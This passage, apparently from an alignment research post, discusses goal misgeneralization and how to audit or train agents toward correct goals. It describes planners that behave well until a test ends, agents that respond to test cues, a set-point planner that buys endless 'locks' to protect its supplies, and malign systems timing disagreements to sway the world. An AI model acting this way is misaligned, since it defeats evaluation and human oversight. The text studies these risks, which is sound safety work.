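1. List candidate goals. Here these are reaching the cheese and reaching the corner.
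2. Choose mazes where the cheese and the corner are far apart, and let the mouse start walking.
3. Disturb one candidate at a time. Move the cheese six squares further away, or add squares to the maze so that the corner is six squares further away.
4. Measure how much of the added distance the mouse makes up by the end of the run. Making up all six squares scores 1, and making up none scores 0.
5. Hide the cheese from the mouse's view, or show it in the wrong place, and check whether any control of the distance to the cheese disappears.

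| Disturbance | Score if the mouse seeks cheese | Score if the mouse seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves six squares away | 1 | 0 |
| Corner moves six squares away | 0 | 1 |

The real mouse would probably score somewhere in between, since it was more likely to go for cheese close to its path. An auditor should therefore repeat the test at many distances and report a curve rather than a single score.

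No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on a trained agent, though researchers have done parts of it. Langosco and colleagues removed the wall that the CoinRun agent had always run toward. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, and another team blinded a different CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. None of them compared the agent's compensation with what would have happened without control and then blocked its senses to confirm the result.

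The first step is the weakest, as it was in Powers's experiments. A program could log a thousand quantities and test them all, but at the usual 5% threshold about 50 would look controlled by chance, so any that passed would need a second test. Two controllers in conflict can also hold a variable at a value that is neither one's target, as the heater and the air conditioner did.

Audits should be more trustworthy for controllers than for planners. A planner that recognizes a test could behave well until the test is over. A controller can't work out that it is being tested, but training may have taught it to respond to a cue that accompanies tests, as the recycling robot responded to the red light on the camera. The auditor can deal with this by varying the test conditions, including ones that seem irrelevant.

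Before anyone relies on such audits, researchers should train agents with known wrong goals and test whether auditors who don't know those goals can find them. The 108 agents that Brown and Young trained would be a good start, because their preferences between unfamiliar objects are already recorded. If the variables identified by the audits didn't predict what those agents did with new objects, audits would deserve much less effort.

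### Training that separates the goal from its proxies

Of the six approaches, broader training changes least under a control-based picture. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where an agent falls furthest short of optimal performance. The theorems about this method concern what policies achieve, so they apply equally to a lookup table and a planner.

The choice of adversary matters, though. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that the agent can still learn the wrong goal if the adversary picks the levels where the agent earns the least. Suppose an agent that runs to the corner earns 0.2 in a cramped level, which is the best possible return there, and 0.3 in a level with the cheese far from the corner, where the best possible return is 0.9. The adversary will pick the cramped level because the agent earns less there. The agent can't do better in that level, so it learns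 nothing about cheese.

Controllers may be easier to cover with tests than planners, because they can only do harm skilfully where their rules still work, which is usually in situations close to their training. This isn't guaranteed, since the mayflies' preference for polarized light kept growing as the polarization rose beyond anything their ancestors had met.

A developer who can't produce a situation that separates the goal from the proxy needs another method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention one in which the agent detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert, accepting some penalty for asking. The red-seeking REACTOR can't detect that a red object isn't a lamp, so it would need a separate detector.

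Broader training would become more urgent if a modest share of separating situations also corrected large agents whose proxies nobody knew in advance. But Brown and Young found that early preferences often persist through later training, so situations added late may not undo what an agent learned first.

### Goals with a set point

Another approach is to give a system goals it can finish. A heater set to 20 degrees, for example, switches off once the room is that warm. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that every animal can balance several objectives, but that current AI has difficulty doing so. Developers usually combine objectives into a weighted sum. Suppose an agent makes ten trips a day, each bringing back one unit of food or water, and earns 1 point per unit of food and 1.1 per unit of water. To maximize its points, it will fetch ten units of water and no food. If its goal is instead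 to have five units of each, it will make five trips for each, and it will stop after ten trips even if it has time for twenty.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns this into a reward. The agent has a set point for each quantity, and its drive is the total distance from them. In the version that *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes, reward is the reduction in deviations from the set points:

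reward = drive before the step − drive after it

An agent with 2 units of food and 4 of water, and set points of 5 for both, has a drive of 4. Without discounting, its rewards add up to its first drive minus its last, so they can never total more than 4. It can't gain reward by starving itself and then eating, because it loses as much reward while starving as it gets back by eating. It could gain reward this way if the designer rewarded only recoveries.

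*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that one general method can solve such problems in both fixed-length and endless discounted tasks. It also covers a variant that counts mismatches in only one direction. If only shortages count, the reward does not discourage hoarding.

Two objections bear on whether set points make a trained system safe. The first is that a planner may treat a set point as one more thing to maximize. With a discount factor γ, the return works out to

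G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives. A planner therefore gains by preventing future disturbances. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody interferes with its supplies and raises its drive by 10 for one step. The average drive is then 0.1. A lock that halves the risk brings it to 0.05, a second lock brings it to 0.025, and there is always another lock to buy. The set point limits how much food the planner wants, but not how certain it wants to be of having it.

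A simple controller such as a heater doesn't have this problem, because it corrects an error after it occurs and doesn't guard against the next one. But some designs come closer to having it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* gives agents a "vulnerable" body: the worse their condition, the harder it is for them to look after themselves. Training therefore rewards them for protecting themselves early.

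The other objection is that training may not produce the intended bounded goal. If food was always scarce in training, so that the agent never had more than four units, "collect food until there are five" and "collect as much food as possible" earned the same reward. The agent that kept gathering shields after destroying the monsters went wrong in a similar way. To learn a set point, an agent therefore needs the same broad training as for other goals, including many situations where it already has enough.

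Critics go further, arguing that any training strong enough to produce great ability will also favour the parts of a network that pursue long-term results, since those parts will control decisions that matter only in the long term. Defenders of bounded goals reply that if such decisions are rare in training, they create little pressure to develop anything sophisticated. They also think bounded agents would be easier to manage, because people can tell when these agents are likely to cause trouble. For example, an agent that wants water is a risk mainly when it is short of water.

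Neither side has much evidence. The most useful experiment would train agents on set points under both scarcity and plenty, then test them in an environment far richer than either. If they still stopped at the set point, that would be strong evidence for the approach, and stronger still if agents that can plan also stopped adding locks.

### Guarantees that don't mention search

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski complains that researchers have misread the arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which used illustrations such as an analogy with evolution to show that misaligned mesa-optimizers are plausible. Some readers then looked for reasons why the analogy didn't apply to their own systems. One person told him that the problem would affect networks trained to pursue reward but not networks trained only to predict text. Demski thinks the core of the problem is that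 nobody has a strong argument that it won't occur, and showing that the analogy doesn't apply to a system doesn't provide one. Concluding that a network has no inner alignment problem because it doesn't search is the same mistake.

A guarantee needs a precise definition of the failure it rules out. Demski wants definitions that include at least everything dangerous, even if they include some harmless things too, and offers several candidates. The red-seeking REACTOR shows which ones would miss a controller:

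| Definition of the failure | Includes the red-seeking REACTOR? |
|---|---|
| Any error on new inputs | yes |
| Errors on new inputs, weighted by how much they matter | yes, where going to the wrong object matters |
| Significant planning or other inference after training | no |
| An explicitly represented goal that is wrong | no, though it would include a missile with the wrong target stored |

The first two also have the advantage that machine learning already has theory about errors on new inputs. The second is needed because even very rare errors can do great damage if they happen at the worst moment.

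A preference for simple programs doesn't guarantee alignment either. A misaligned controller can easily be simpler than a well-behaved one, since detecting red is simpler than recognizing a lamp. People sometimes suggest that a misaligned system must be more complicated because it has to represent its own goals as well as the task, but Demski says that nobody knows how to prove this.

The post examines a method with a proof behind it, which the researcher Michael Cohen had defended. Developers train many systems and let them act only when they all agree, and otherwise ask a person. If at least one system is safe and always as accurate as the rest, the others can't cause a harmful action, because the safe one will disagree. Demski suggests that if one training run in ten gives a safe system, about ten runs would be enough for a high chance of safety. If the runs are independent, ten give a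 chance of about 65%, and reaching 99% takes 44. But they are unlikely to be independent. If all the lamps in training are red, a hundred copies of REACTOR may all learn to seek red, so they would agree even when heading for the wrong object.

Demski's decisive objection to asking for help when systems disagree is that a malign system could choose when to disagree, and so use the requests to influence the world. A mesa-controller that doesn't plan wouldn't time its disagreements this way, so the method looks more promising for controllers than for planners. It still has a practical weakness, because systems disagree most in unusual situations, and a self-driving car may need to swerve when it stops to ask for help.

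The second theorem on minimax regret is probably the best existing example of what Demski wants, although it assumes a correct reward in every situation. Formal work would deserve more effort if somebody proved a similar result under weaker assumptions about the reward, for training methods that developers already use. Without such a result, researchers doing formal work could probably learn more by testing agents.
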